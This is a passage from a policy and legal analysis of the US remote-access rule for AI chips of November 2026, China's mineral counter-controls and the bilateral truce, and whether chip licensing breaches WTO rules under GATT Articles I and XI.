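BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which replaces the Diffusion Rule, took effect on 19 November 2026. It is an interim final rule, meaning it applies immediately while BIS collects comments, here until 19 January 2027. The rule uses the term "Super Intelligence" for AI, as a presidential order now requires.

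BIS (2026) said in its press release that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. In *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said this was unprecedented in their experience.

Before the BIS interim final rule on remote access to supercomputing, a Chinese company that could not buy H100s could rent them in another country. The law firm Wiley's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this gap to a January 2009 BIS opinion, reaffirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over a network is not an export. BIS has largely kept that position and controls chip exports instead. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre abroad if it knows the centre will provide a "significant" volume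 of compute to companies headquartered in, or with an ultimate parent in, a D:5 country or Macau. Officials review applications case by case.

"Significant" means a total of more than 12 million TPP. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s. It is equivalent to only about 330 B200s, which fit into five of Nvidia's 72-chip racks. The number of chips a Chinese customer can rent without triggering the rule will keep falling as chips improve, unless BIS raises the threshold.

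The limit of 760 H100s is well below the 10,000 to 100,000 chips that Barnett estimated are needed to train a leading model, so the rule also affects Chinese firms that rent chips to train smaller models or run finished ones. The limit is hard to police from outside. Judging by the power draw of the 20,000-chip cluster described earlier, 760 H100s use just under one megawatt, so a satellite is unlikely to identify the building that houses them by its power use.

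BIS anticipated that operators might split a customer's work between sites. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the threshold applies across "linked data centers", meaning sites networked to share resources and balance workloads as a unified whole. A Chinese firm could perhaps still rent 700 H100s at each of several unconnected sites, but training one large model across all of them would probably require a connection that makes them count as linked.

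The licence requirement can also arise after delivery. If a data centre buys chips for local customers and later starts renting more than the permitted amount to a Chinese firm, it needs a licence for the change of use, even if it bought the chips second-hand. No de minimis allowance applies to American chips built into a foreign server. Data centres that were already renting more than the permitted amount to Chinese firms when the rule appeared have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster call some of BIS's assertions about the legality of those earlier arrangements contestable.

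BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, the software that picks products for online shoppers or posts for social media users, saying they do not pose the same threat. The exemption spares a good deal of ordinary business. But a data centre now has to know what its customer is computing as well as who owns the customer, because the same chips can rank videos or train a language model. The rule also appears to exclude data centres inside the United States, since it applies to exports and to transfers within foreign countries.

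A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because BIS sees a higher than normal risk that chips sent there will be diverted. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. Companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter reports the shipment. An American cloud company in Malaysia can therefore receive chips without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for one. American ownership may make diversion less likely, but the exemption also gives American firms a commercial advantage.

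BIS also announced that it would watch for governments that tolerate evasion. It said the possible consequences included import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower standing in the US export control system.

BIS formally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule, including the worldwide licence requirement, several licence exceptions and the control on model weights. It restored the earlier licence requirements for country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, but kept the worldwide scope that the Diffusion Rule had given the foreign direct product rule for AI chips. The Trump administration has therefore abandoned Biden's national caps but still claims jurisdiction over these chips wherever they go.

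### Reactions in China and Malaysia

China's Commerce Ministry warned on 17 November that it would take countermeasures if the United States acted unilaterally on remote access, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

Malaysia has more to lose from the licence requirement than most countries because it has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021. Its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, nevertheless said on 18 November that data centres should comply (AsiaOne, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026). He also wanted the United States to clarify the licensing requirements and the rules on serving third parties (The Star, *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports*, 2026). Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions,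 probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reported that, the day before the rule took effect, Malaysia was still waiting for Washington to communicate the requirements officially so that it could notify its 117 approved data-centre projects.

Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim set a limit on this cooperation on 1 December. The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) reports that he told parliament Malaysia would accept a condition that chips American companies make in the country go only to the United States, but not one that stopped Chinese or other foreign companies from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets. Both conditions are part of wider talks with Washington and concern chips made in Malaysia, whereas the November rule restricts chips arriving there. Anwar seems to accept American authority over American companies but not over others.

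Malaysia has also ordered its data centres not to host, lease capacity to or do business with Megaspeed and the six affiliates. The wider rule is harder to enforce. Johari told parliament on 1 December that Malaysian regulators and customs officers lack complete records of who buys Nvidia's chips in the country, and asked how they could enforce the American rules "if we don't even know who are importing these chips". He has asked Washington for a list of the importers, which Malaysia would use to track shipments in a public registry. BIS will soon hold much of this information, because exporters must now report shipments to American-owned companies in Malaysia and apply for licences for other shipments there.

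## Why governments restrict compute on their own

A government that restricts compute on its own, as the United States did again in November 2026, avoids a long negotiation, but its companies risk losing customers to foreign competitors, and it risks provoking the country it targets. Governments accept these risks for several reasons, some more convincing than others.

### Speed

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) filed the remote access rule on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later, according to Morrison Foerster. An international body that works on a yearly cycle, as Wassenaar and the EU do, cannot match that pace. BIS does not have to consult domestically either, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets it change its rules without prior notice. BIS cites this power in its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026).

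Surprise is a better reason than speed for governments to act alone. If suppliers spend a year openly negotiating controls on a chipmaking machine, Chinese factories can stock up on it in the meantime. Speed explains less than it seems to. The Trump administration dropped the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025 and took eighteen months to replace it, even though no foreign government could block the replacement. In that time it could have consulted the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan.

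### Control of a chokepoint

A government gains little by restricting something that buyers can easily get elsewhere, so it tends to act alone where its own firms dominate. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) rates the G7 and its partners as dominant in semiconductors and cloud computing, and China as dominant in critical raw materials. Export controls follow the same division, with the United States restricting chips and chipmaking machines and China restricting minerals, above all the 17 metals known as rare earths. China refines more than 90% of the world's supply of these metals, according to *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026), a short briefing from Global Rift, a small newsletter.

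A chokepoint makes it possible for a government to act unilaterally, but does not explain why it wants to. The Netherlands has a chokepoint in EUV lithography and Japan has one in photoresists, but it was the United States that led the way in restricting sales to China and then pressed them to follow.

Licensing also gives the government that controls a chokepoint useful information, because applicants have to state who will receive the goods and what for. SIPRI notes that China's mineral controls have given it a far more detailed picture of which foreign companies, including European ones, depend on its products.

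### Military denial or a technological lead

American officials have defended the chip controls as a way both to weaken China's military and to keep the United States ahead in technology. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, hoped that export controls would over time "degrade [adversaries'] battlefield capabilities". *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), a study of what CoCom's history implies for the chip controls, quotes the remark. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* describes a more ambitious strategy, in which the controls hold back China's compute while industrial policy and foreign partnerships expand America's. The goal is to be first to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

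These aims call for different controls. A government that wants to keep chips out of weapons programmes can concentrate on military buyers and a fairly short list of goods. Its allies share the security benefit, so they have a reason to join. A government that wants to stay ahead in AI has to restrict any chip that could train a competitive commercial model, and much of the benefit goes to its own companies. I see little reason for Dutch or Korean firms to give up sales to protect American firms' lead. I suspect this disagreement does more to prevent joint controls than slow procedures do.

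The list of controlled technologies has also grown. Biden's officials called their policy "small yard, high fence", meaning strict controls on very few technologies. Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence* finds that the controls have effectively expanded to whole supply chains. Supporters of tighter controls accept rising economic costs because advanced compute could affect the future balance of military power. Critics answer that nobody has clearly defined or measured the security gains.

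The latest version of this dispute concerns recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, describes two camps. The AI company Anthropic and many supporters of strict controls believe that the United States has only a short time to use its lead in compute, and that it can slow its own development for safety's sake only if China slows down too. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and others see self-improvement as another step in ordinary progress, and expect tighter controls to speed up China's efforts to make its own chips. If Anthropic is right about the timing, speed becomes a much stronger argument for acting alone, because a coalition that takes three years to form would arrive too late.

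### Backfill and the cost to allies

Suppliers find it hard to act together because when one country bans sales, firms in another can sell more. In an invented example, a buyer purchases 100 machines a year, 60 from country A and 40 from country B. Country A then bans its sales. Country B's firms have enough spare capacity to replace half of those 60, so they sell 30 more.

| | A sells | B sells | Buyer receives |
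|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No controls | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| A restricts alone | 0 | 70 | 70 |
| A and B both restrict | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Country A has given up 60 sales to deprive the buyer of 30 machines. If B now joined the ban, the buyer would lose the remaining 70 machines and A would lose no more sales, but B would lose all 70 of its own. B would have lost only 40 if it had joined before A acted, so by moving first, A has increased the number of sales B must give up to cooperate.

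Country A can offer B compensation, such as subsidies, orders from A's own factories or better access to A's market. The offer has to be worth as much as the profit on 70 machines to leave B no worse off than if it refused. A promise from B not to backfill would be cheaper. B would keep its original 40 sales and forgo 30, and the buyer would receive 40 machines instead of 70.

Extraterritorial controls cost A even less. If B's machines depend on A's technology, A can require a licence for their sale and refuse to grant it. The buyer then gets nothing, and B bears the whole loss without compensation. This is why the foreign direct product rule is attractive, and why allied governments resent such rules.

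The example assumes that the two countries' machines are interchangeable and that B has spare capacity. Neither is always true, since nobody can replace ASML's EUV machines and memory makers had already sold all their output in 2026. Still, American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* observes that American controls have historically been stricter than those in Europe and Asia, and that foreign companies have filled the gap.

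Park (2026), in *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work*, argues that the United States must acknowledge and offset the uneven costs its controls impose on allied economies. Firms in the countries that make memory chips and chipmaking machines often depend on Chinese customers. In 2023, after sales of chipmaking equipment to China surged, the United States persuaded Japan to restrict exports of key machines. Some politicians and business leaders in Tokyo feared this would harm Japanese firms and provoke Beijing.

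Allies also fear retaliation if they join a ban, and the table does not include the losses this could cause. An ally may lose sales of other goods, or lose supplies that its factories need. Compensation for lost machine sales alone would then be too little.

Nvidia's figures give some idea of the revenue at stake, although they concern the country that imposed the controls. Huang told members of Congress on 1 December 2026 that the Chinese market Nvidia had left behind was worth about $100 billion a year (Cameron, 2026, *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says*), though he has an obvious interest in a high estimate. Nvidia's sales of licensed data-centre chips to China were $2.4 billion in the quarter to 25 October 2026 (AsiaOne, 2026, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*). At that rate, annual sales would be roughly a tenth of Huang's figure,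 but the quarter's sales included only older chips and came while Beijing was limiting imports.

### China's counter-controls

China began extending its export controls to critical materials in 2023, in response first to American technology restrictions and later to tariffs. In December 2024, a day after the United States announced its controls on high-bandwidth memory, China banned most exports to the United States of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials. Chipmakers and arms manufacturers use several of these. In the same notice, China banned exports of any dual-use goods to American military users.

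In April 2025 China began requiring licences to export seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, which are used in the strong magnets in electric vehicles and missiles. It also banned dual-use exports to 16 American organisations, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026).

China's October 2025 rules went further, covering five more rare earths, some battery, graphite and processing technology, and some goods made abroad. Makhana Mornings' *China extends a limited export-control pause to January 10* (2026), a brief news summary, explains that the rules could cover a foreign product if it contained Chinese rare earths or its maker had used Chinese technology. The United States claims jurisdiction over foreign chips on much the same grounds. China had objected to extraterritorial controls for years, but adopted them once it had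 a chokepoint of its own.

### The truce and its extension

In September 2025, shortly before China's October announcement, the United States tightened its own rules. Under its affiliates rule, a company at least half owned by firms on the Entity List needs the same licences as those firms. Without the rule, a listed company could buy through a subsidiary with a different name. AI chips already required a licence for any Chinese-owned buyer, so the rule matters mainly for less advanced goods.

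Presidents Trump and Xi met in South Korea in the autumn of 2025. In November both governments suspended some of their controls for a year. The United States paused the affiliates rule, and China paused its October controls and the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony. Global Rift points out that the pause did not cover China's April licensing requirements for seven rare earths.

When the year ended, both governments extended most of the suspensions by two months rather than reviving or repealing the controls. Global Times' *China extends suspension of measures on 11 US entities for two months* (2026) links the Chinese decisions to trade talks in New York and Washington in September 2026.

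| Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| US affiliates rule | Suspended to 10 January 2027 |
| Chinese rare-earth and battery rules of October 2025 | Suspended to 10 January 2027 |
| Chinese ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for the US | Suspended to 27 January 2027 |
| Chinese ban on dual-use exports to US military users | In force |
| Chinese licences for seven rare earths, April 2025 | In force |

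China announced on 24 November that it would extend its suspension of some mineral export controls, according to *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). By then the American remote access rule had been law for five days, and China's Commerce Ministry had threatened countermeasures against it. A researcher at a Chinese government institute told Global Times, in *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026), that the extension showed goodwill and flexibility. The extension also let China keep the threat of restoring the controls. A factory cannot find a new source of gallium in two months, so each deadline gives Beijing another chance to bargain, as the affiliates rule does for Washington.

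### Chip sales as bargaining chips

The Trump administration has also traded access to the chips themselves. In April 2025 it stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a weaker chip designed for the Chinese market. It reversed the decision after Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from such sales. Former officials from Trump's first term protested in a letter to the Commerce Secretary, and other critics of China assumed that Washington wanted concessions in trade talks (Phenomenal World, 2025).

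In late 2025 Trump agreed to sales of the much stronger H200. Huang testified that Trump first asked for 50% of the proceeds, that Huang proposed 15%, and that they settled on 25%. The government collects the money as an import tariff. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, and Nvidia brings them to the United States and pays the 25% before they go to China. The chips may take this route because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. On sales of $2.4 billion, a 25% charge would bring in about $600 million.

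The payment does not make an H200 less useful to a Chinese laboratory or army, so if the sales are safe, the security case for the earlier ban was weak. Cameron reports that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 580,000 H200s for Chinese firms, according to files that a congressional committee released on 19 November 2026. The buyers included Alibaba and Tencent, which the Pentagon designates as Chinese military companies. Also on 19 November, the United States began to restrict Chinese firms' remote access to more than about 760 such chips.

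The Chinese government wanted the chips less than the US government had expected. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported in August that China was admitting small numbers and that buyers had to keep most of their American allowance, apparently up to 100,000 chips each, outside the mainland. By November about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong, according to AsiaOne, while several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Nvidia then stopped shipping licensed chips to China without explaining why.

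Conceding something gains little if the other side is trying to do without it. The sales also weaken America's position with its allies. Park notes that disagreements within the administration over the H20 had already made its commitment to the controls look doubtful. Washington is poorly placed to ask the Dutch government to give up sales for security while taking a quarter of the price of American ones.

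### China's draft controls on AI technology

On 16 October 2026 China proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to its catalogue of banned and restricted exports. Under the draft, Chinese firms could not export the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, or AI agents built for defence and critical infrastructure. PBS News' *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026) reports that firms could face restrictions on exporting models with 2 trillion or more parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model, including its weights. The draft also covers some designs for AI and memory chips.

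Under the draft, foreign customers could still use the models through websites, apps and programming interfaces, and technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers would be exempt, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). China would therefore control the transfer of a model but not remote access to it. The United States, by contrast, restricted remote access to chips a month later and repealed its own control on model weights.

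The public consultation closed on 15 November. Exporters have had to register certain technology transfers since the day of the announcement, and the AI companies DeepSeek and MiniMax reportedly did so within a week, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026).

China's Commerce Ministry says the proposed controls would prevent misuse and keep AI under human control. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* repeats the official position that the revision is routine and aimed at no country. That may be partly true, since the draft also covers solar panels and gene therapy. But the revision would also give Beijing something new to bargain with, this time in a field where Chinese firms are strong exporters rather than suppliers of raw materials.

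### Does acting alone work?

In *AI American Dream*, Feith argues that the controls have worked. Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's, and could be 17 times as powerful by 2027. Huawei's recent Ascend 950PR still trails Nvidia's H100 from 2022. The comparison alone does not prove that the controls caused the gap, but Huawei's loss of access to TSMC's factories in 2020 is a plausible mechanism.

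Unilateral action has also led other governments to act. Japan restricted exports of chipmaking machines after the United States had acted, and Malaysia told its data centres to comply with the November 2026 rule. Without an American rule already in force, either government could have waited for the other suppliers to go first. But both cases involved pressure or dependence as well as persuasion, so they provide little evidence of how long the cooperation would last if American leverage declined.

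The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* grants that the controls bought time but argues that they pushed Chinese firms to develop their own chips and more efficient models. Smuggling has also weakened the controls. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. That would be about 1.2 million chips at the power use of the H100 cluster described earlier, or fewer if many were newer, higher-power models.

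Part of the evidence from Nanos and colleagues comes from trade statistics. China records where imports were made, while Taiwan records where it ships exports, so a server that travels through Malaysia appears as Taiwanese in China's figures but as an export to Malaysia in Taiwan's. China reports 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan does. Some of these servers are ordinary, unrestricted ones, but those arriving through Indonesia and Malaysia have average prices of $350,000 to $450,000 each, which suggests that many contain AI chips. Nanos and colleagues estimate the visible trade at about $11 billion or more in 2026. The exact total is uncertain, but enforcing a control against evasion on this scale requires help from customs services in other countries.

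SIPRI's researchers are more concerned about trust. Governments that suddenly impose or withdraw controls, or trade them for concessions, give others little reason to share information or align their own rules. They also set an example, and some European commentators now want the EU to use controls on advanced chip technology "as a tool of deterrence" against China. The researchers advise against this, but admit that China might continue to use its controls coercively even if everyone else showed restraint. A government that expects this has less reason to give up its own leverage.

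Rhodium Group tried to put numbers on the choice facing Washington. In its first scenario, Trump makes deals with China and lets Chinese firms rent American compute through the large US cloud companies. In the other, the United States restricts remote access, suppresses smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences. Strict enforcement would double the American lead in compute in 2027, from 6 times what Chinese firms have to 12 times. The results for 2030 depend heavily on how many chips China manages to make itself:

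| Growth in China's own chip production | US lead in 2030 with deals | US lead in 2030 with strict controls |
|---|---:|---:|
| Weak | 5 times | 17 times |
| Strong | 3 times | 5 times |

For any given level of Chinese production, strict controls leave the United States further ahead. But if strict controls caused the strong growth in Chinese production, as Huang's side predicts, the American lead in 2030 would be fivefold under either policy, and the United States would have lost sales without widening it. The figures don't show whether strict controls would cause that growth. Rhodium thinks an inconsistent mix of the two policies is most likely, because the White House fears Chinese retaliation and listens to advisers who disagree.

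How fast Chinese production grows also depends partly on the Dutch and Japanese governments, which control exports of many of the machines Chinese factories need.

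## What WTO law says about export restrictions

China's December 2022 complaint to the WTO about the American chip controls relies mainly on two rules in the GATT, the trade treaty that the WTO administers. Article XI forbids most bans and limits on trade, and Article I requires members to treat their trading partners equally. Governments usually invoke these rules against import barriers, but they also cover exports.

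The GATT also has exceptions, including one for security in Article XXI. A panel, the group of experts that first rules on a WTO dispute, normally decides whether a measure breaks a rule before it considers whether an exception excuses it. If chip licensing breaks no rule, the United States does not need an exception.

### Bans, licences and taxes

Article XI:1 of the GATT forbids "prohibitions or restrictions other than duties, taxes or other charges" on exports to other members. It lists export licences as one form of restriction. The drafters wanted governments that limit trade to use tariffs instead of quotas.

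Under the most-favoured-nation rule in Article I:1, a government that grants an advantage to goods destined for one country must grant it "immediately and unconditionally" to like goods destined for every WTO member. The rule covers export formalities as well as duties. *Export Controls Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade* (Jaffe, 2026), the fullest recent analysis of the chip dispute, mistakenly describes Article I as outlawing most-favoured-nation treatment, which the article requires.

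Export taxes are largely exempt from these rules. Article XI:1 expressly excludes duties and taxes, and most members have never promised to limit their export taxes. A government could therefore tax chip exports at 200%, ending almost all sales abroad, and still comply with Article XI. It would have to charge the same rate for every destination, though, because a tax on sales to China alone would breach Article I. The United States cannot use export taxes because its Constitution bans them. China gave up most of its freedom to use them when it joined the WTO in 2001 and promised, in paragraph 11.3 of its Accession Protocol, to eliminate export taxes on all but a list of products.

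### What panels have said about licences

The first important case concerned chips. In 1986 Japan agreed with the United States to stop its firms from selling chips abroad below cost. The Japanese trade ministry asked the firms not to make such sales and used production forecasts to press them to make fewer chips. It also required exporters to report their prices, on penalty of a fine or up to six months in prison. This raised prices for buyers elsewhere. Hong Kong said that the price of one common memory chip had risen 30 to 40% in a year.

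The European Economic Community, the forerunner of the EU, brought *Japan – Semi-Conductors*. Japan replied that its requests to firms were not legally binding and that the firms held back exports in their own interest. In its 1988 report, the panel rejected this defence because Article XI:1 applies to "measures", whatever their legal status. For the requests to count as measures, it was enough that firms had good reason to comply and that the scheme depended on the government.

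The panel ruled separately that Japan's delays in issuing export licences were a breach. Until November 1987, Japanese officials had checked prices while screening the same exports for CoCom, Wassenaar's Cold War predecessor, and some licences had taken up to three months. Japan said the delays were administrative and that it had never refused a licence because of price. But in an earlier case on import licences, a licence issued on the fifth working day had counted as automatic, and the panel saw no reason to judge export licences by a different standard. Japan had separated the price checks from the CoCom screening by the time of the ruling. In March 1989 it said it would collect export prices only after shipment (Raghavan 1989, *Japan Modifies Microchip Export Monitoring*).

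The Europeans had not asked the panel to examine the CoCom controls, so it did not decide whether requiring an export licence for security reasons breaches Article XI. But Japan's agreement with Washington did not excuse its restrictions. Governments that agree on chip controls with each other are therefore no better protected under Article XI than a government that acts alone.

Eleven years later the United States challenged India's import licences in *India – Quantitative Restrictions*. India issued licences for many consumer goods on "merit", and only to firms it classed as actual users. It defended the system as transparent, with published criteria, written reasons for refusals and a right of appeal. The WTO panel held that any discretionary licence requirement is a restriction, because officials may refuse some trade. This is the clearest ruling on official discretion, but India had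 conceded that its licences restricted imports, so the point was not strongly contested.

In *China – Raw Materials*, the United States, the EU and Mexico challenged China's export duties, quotas and licences for materials such as magnesium, zinc and fluorspar. The law firm Mayer Brown (2011) noted the panel's finding that requiring a licence for goods under an export restriction did not in itself breach Article XI:1. A licence could implement a restriction that another WTO provision justified, as long as the licence added no further limit. China's licences did add a limit, because officials could demand an unspecified number of "other" documents.

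Jaffe thinks this reasoning may give the United States some protection, if its licensing criteria are clear enough and a panel accepts its security defence. That protection is weak, because a later panel could adopt the reasoning but could not cite it as settled law. On appeal, the WTO's Appellate Body decided that the panel should not have considered the licensing claims, because of how the complainants had framed their request. It declared the findings "moot and of no legal effect", according to the WTO's *Findings and Conclusions in the Appellate Body Report WT/DS394/AB/R* (2014).

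In the same appeal, the United States made an argument that may later be used against its own chip controls. China had said that its licensing could breach Article XI:1 only if officials actually refused licences. According to the WTO report's summary of their submissions, the United States and Mexico replied that the uncertainty created by official discretion was itself a restriction, even if no licence was refused. They were challenging a power to demand undefined documents, but an exporter waiting for BIS to decide on a chip sale to China faces much the same uncertainty.

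*China – Rare Earths* followed in 2014. The United States, the EU and Japan challenged China's controls on rare earths, tungsten and molybdenum. The panel found that the quotas breached Article XI:1 and the export duties breached paragraph 11.3 of China's Protocol, according to the legal news site JD Supra. China's rules about which firms could export, such as a minimum capital requirement, also breached the Protocol, but not Article XI. China defended the duties under the GATT's general exceptions, which cover matters such as health and conservation. *WTO Law and the Right to Regulate*, published by the American Society of International Law, explains that the Appellate Body had already ruled out this defence in the raw materials case, because paragraph 11.3 does not mention China's right to regulate trade.

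After losing, China removed its duties and quotas on the disputed raw materials from January 2013, and those on rare earths, tungsten and molybdenum during 2015. But it still required licences for rare earths, and in April 2025 it introduced security licences for seven of them. If discretionary licences breach Article XI, these do too, so China cannot make that argument against the United States without exposing its own controls to the same challenge.

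### China's complaint against the chip controls

China opened dispute DS615 on 12 December 2022, two months after the first American chip rules, by requesting consultations, the talks a government must hold before it can ask for a panel. It expanded the complaint in February 2023, September 2023 and January 2025. In the last revision, which followed the American controls of December 2024, China objected that BIS presumed approval for some other destinations but not for China. It also objected to the licence requirement for companies with Chinese headquarters or parents.

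China's claims go beyond the GATT to three other WTO agreements: TRIMS on investment measures, TRIPS on intellectual property and GATS on services.

| Provision | Duty | China's claim |
|---|---|---|
| GATT I:1 | Treat exports to all members equally | Products bound for China face stricter rules than like products bound elsewhere |
| GATT XI:1 | No export bans or restrictive licences | The controls restrict exports to China |
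| GATT X:1 | Publish trade rules promptly | The United States told some chip companies to apply for licences before it published the rule |
| GATT X:3 | Administer trade rules uniformly and impartially | The United States does not do so |
| TRIMS 2 | No investment measures that breach GATT XI | The controls are such measures |
| TRIPS 28 | Let patent owners transfer and license patents | The controls prevent them from doing so |
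| GATS VI | Administer rules on services fairly and allow review of decisions | The limits on Americans' work for Chinese chipmakers fail both tests |

The claims under Articles I and XI matter most. The TRIMS claim depends on the Article XI claim. The two Article X claims concern how the United States made and applied its rules, so it could lose on both and still keep the controls. Jaffe leaves the Article X, TRIPS and GATS claims largely unexamined.

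China also attacked the breadth of the American system. It counted 2,800 items on the American control list, compared with about 1,800 under multilateral agreements, and said a trader might need as many as 29 steps to comply. It argued that the system's real purpose is to preserve the American technological lead. Motive has little bearing on whether a measure breaches Articles I and XI, but it could be very important to a security defence.

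The United States agreed to talk but said that national security questions were "not susceptible to review or capable of resolution by WTO dispute settlement". It did not argue that its licences complied with Articles I and XI.

Russia and Taiwan asked to join the consultations. A member with a substantial trade interest can join if the responding government agrees, although it usually takes no active part, according to the Taipei Times (2023). The United States admitted Taiwan but turned Russia down because of the invasion of Ukraine and because it did not accept that Russia had a substantial interest. The American ambassador to the WTO, Pagán (2023), cited Taiwan's 26% share of global semiconductor revenue in 2021 and repeated that the WTO could not review security matters.

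Third World Network, a research and advocacy group, explains that WTO rules require a government to reply to a request for consultations within 10 days and start them within 30. If the talks fail, the complainant can ask for a panel. Jaffe found in 2026 that China's dispute had not reached a panel. The Office of the US Trade Representative's page on the dispute, *Measures on Certain Semiconductor and other Products, and Related Services and Technologies*, lists it as pending and shows no panel. China's last known revision of its complaint predates the remote access rule of November 2026, so China would have to revise the complaint again or file a new one to challenge that rule.

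### Does a chip licence breach Article XI?

Jaffe calls the legality of the controls "a surprisingly close call", even before considering any exception. Article XI:1 names export licences, but its drafters wanted tariffs to replace quotas, so they may have meant only licences that share out a quota. No panel has applied Article XI to a security licence. CoCom operated alongside the GATT for four decades, and governments rarely treated its controls as a trade law matter. Jaffe also notes that the complainants in *China – Rare Earths* did not challenge China's conditions for becoming an exporter under Article XI, which suggests they did not think it covered limits unrelated to quotas.

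The quota argument does not fit the cases well. In *Japan – Semi-Conductors*, the delays that the panel condemned came from price checks, although Jaffe reads the case as one about licences that worked like a quota system. India's discretionary licences were not simply a way to divide up a quota either. The rare earths complainants had a good reason to leave Article XI aside, because China's Protocol contained specific promises about who could export. Two of the three, the United States and the EU, had used Article XI against Chinese licensing in the raw materials case. South Korea also relied on Article XI in 2019, when it complained about Japanese licences for chipmaking chemicals, although it withdrew the case in 2023 before any ruling.

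The history of CoCom is better evidence for Jaffe's side, but governments may have chosen not to challenge security controls because they expected an exception to cover them. That would explain the lack of rulings, but it would not show that Article XI permits the licences.

Under existing rulings, American licence requirements for AI chips bound for China probably breach Article XI:1, because BIS can refuse a licence. Its case-by-case review of weaker chips is also discretionary. The H200 approvals do not change this, because the *India* panel objected to the power to refuse. China could bring a case without producing a refused licence, since a member can challenge a rule "as such" if it requires officials to breach the GATT.

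The foreign direct product rule is a harder case. When the United States uses it to restrict TSMC's shipments of Taiwanese-made chips to China, it restricts exports from outside its own territory. Article XI:1 covers restrictions that a member maintains on "the exportation or sale for export of any product" and does not expressly require the product to leave that member's own territory. A panel could therefore apply it to extraterritorial controls, but none has, and Jaffe leaves the question to later research.

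### Unequal treatment under Article I

American chip rules differ openly by destination. An exporter can send an H200 to a Japanese company in Japan without a licence but needs a licence to send one to a Chinese company in China. Not needing a licence is an advantage in the ordinary sense of the word, and the two chips are identical. WTO members other than China could also complain, because since November 2026 the United States has required licences for most shipments to Malaysia, Singapore and three other member countries.

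Jaffe is sceptical of this claim because no panel seems to have applied Article I to a security export control. When Czechoslovakia brought such a claim in 1949, the other governments decided the case under Article XXI. Jaffe adds that the complainants in *China – Rare Earths* did not invoke Article I. But China's rare earth quotas applied to exports to all countries, so the complainants had little basis for an Article I claim. In *Japan – Semi-Conductors* the Europeans did invoke Article I, because Japan monitored sales to some countries and not others. The panel declined to rule on that claim because it had already found a breach of Article XI. Panels often stop once they have enough to decide a case, which helps explain why there are so few rulings on the point.

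The wording of Article I favours China, but the lack of precedent makes its claim less certain than the one under Article XI. The wording also complicates coordination, because an agreement among allies on which countries may receive chips is harder to reconcile with Article I than a country-neutral list like Wassenaar's. Which approach they choose matters much less under Article XI, since requiring a discretionary licence for every destination is still a restriction.

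### The duty to notify

In 2012 the WTO's Council for Trade in Goods told members to notify all their quantitative restrictions, including those on exports, and to name the WTO provision that justifies each one. WTO guidance lists Article XXI among the possible justifications. Under the same guidance, members should also notify and justify restrictions they adopt under outside treaties, such as those on narcotics and endangered species. Jaffe infers that controls agreed in the export control regimes would need a WTO justification too.

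This guidance weakens the case for treating security licences as outside Article XI, because a government would not need to justify a restriction that Article XI did not cover. But the guidance does not bind a panel. Members also have a reason not to notify their controls, because the *India* panel treated India's notification of its import limits to another WTO committee as an admission that they were quantitative restrictions. A government that notified its chip controls and cited Article XXI would risk conceding that they are quantitative restrictions, which is the first part of the case against it.

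Jaffe knows of no American notification of the chip controls, and China's complaint does not mention the omission. Elsewhere in the WTO, China called on the United States, Japan and the Netherlands in April 2023 to notify their reported agreement on chip exports and the measures that followed (Taipei Times, 2023). The 2012 decision covers the resulting Dutch and Japanese licence rules more clearly than it covers the agreement itself. Full notification would help governments compare their control lists, but it would not help customs officers trace smuggled servers.

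### Goods or services?

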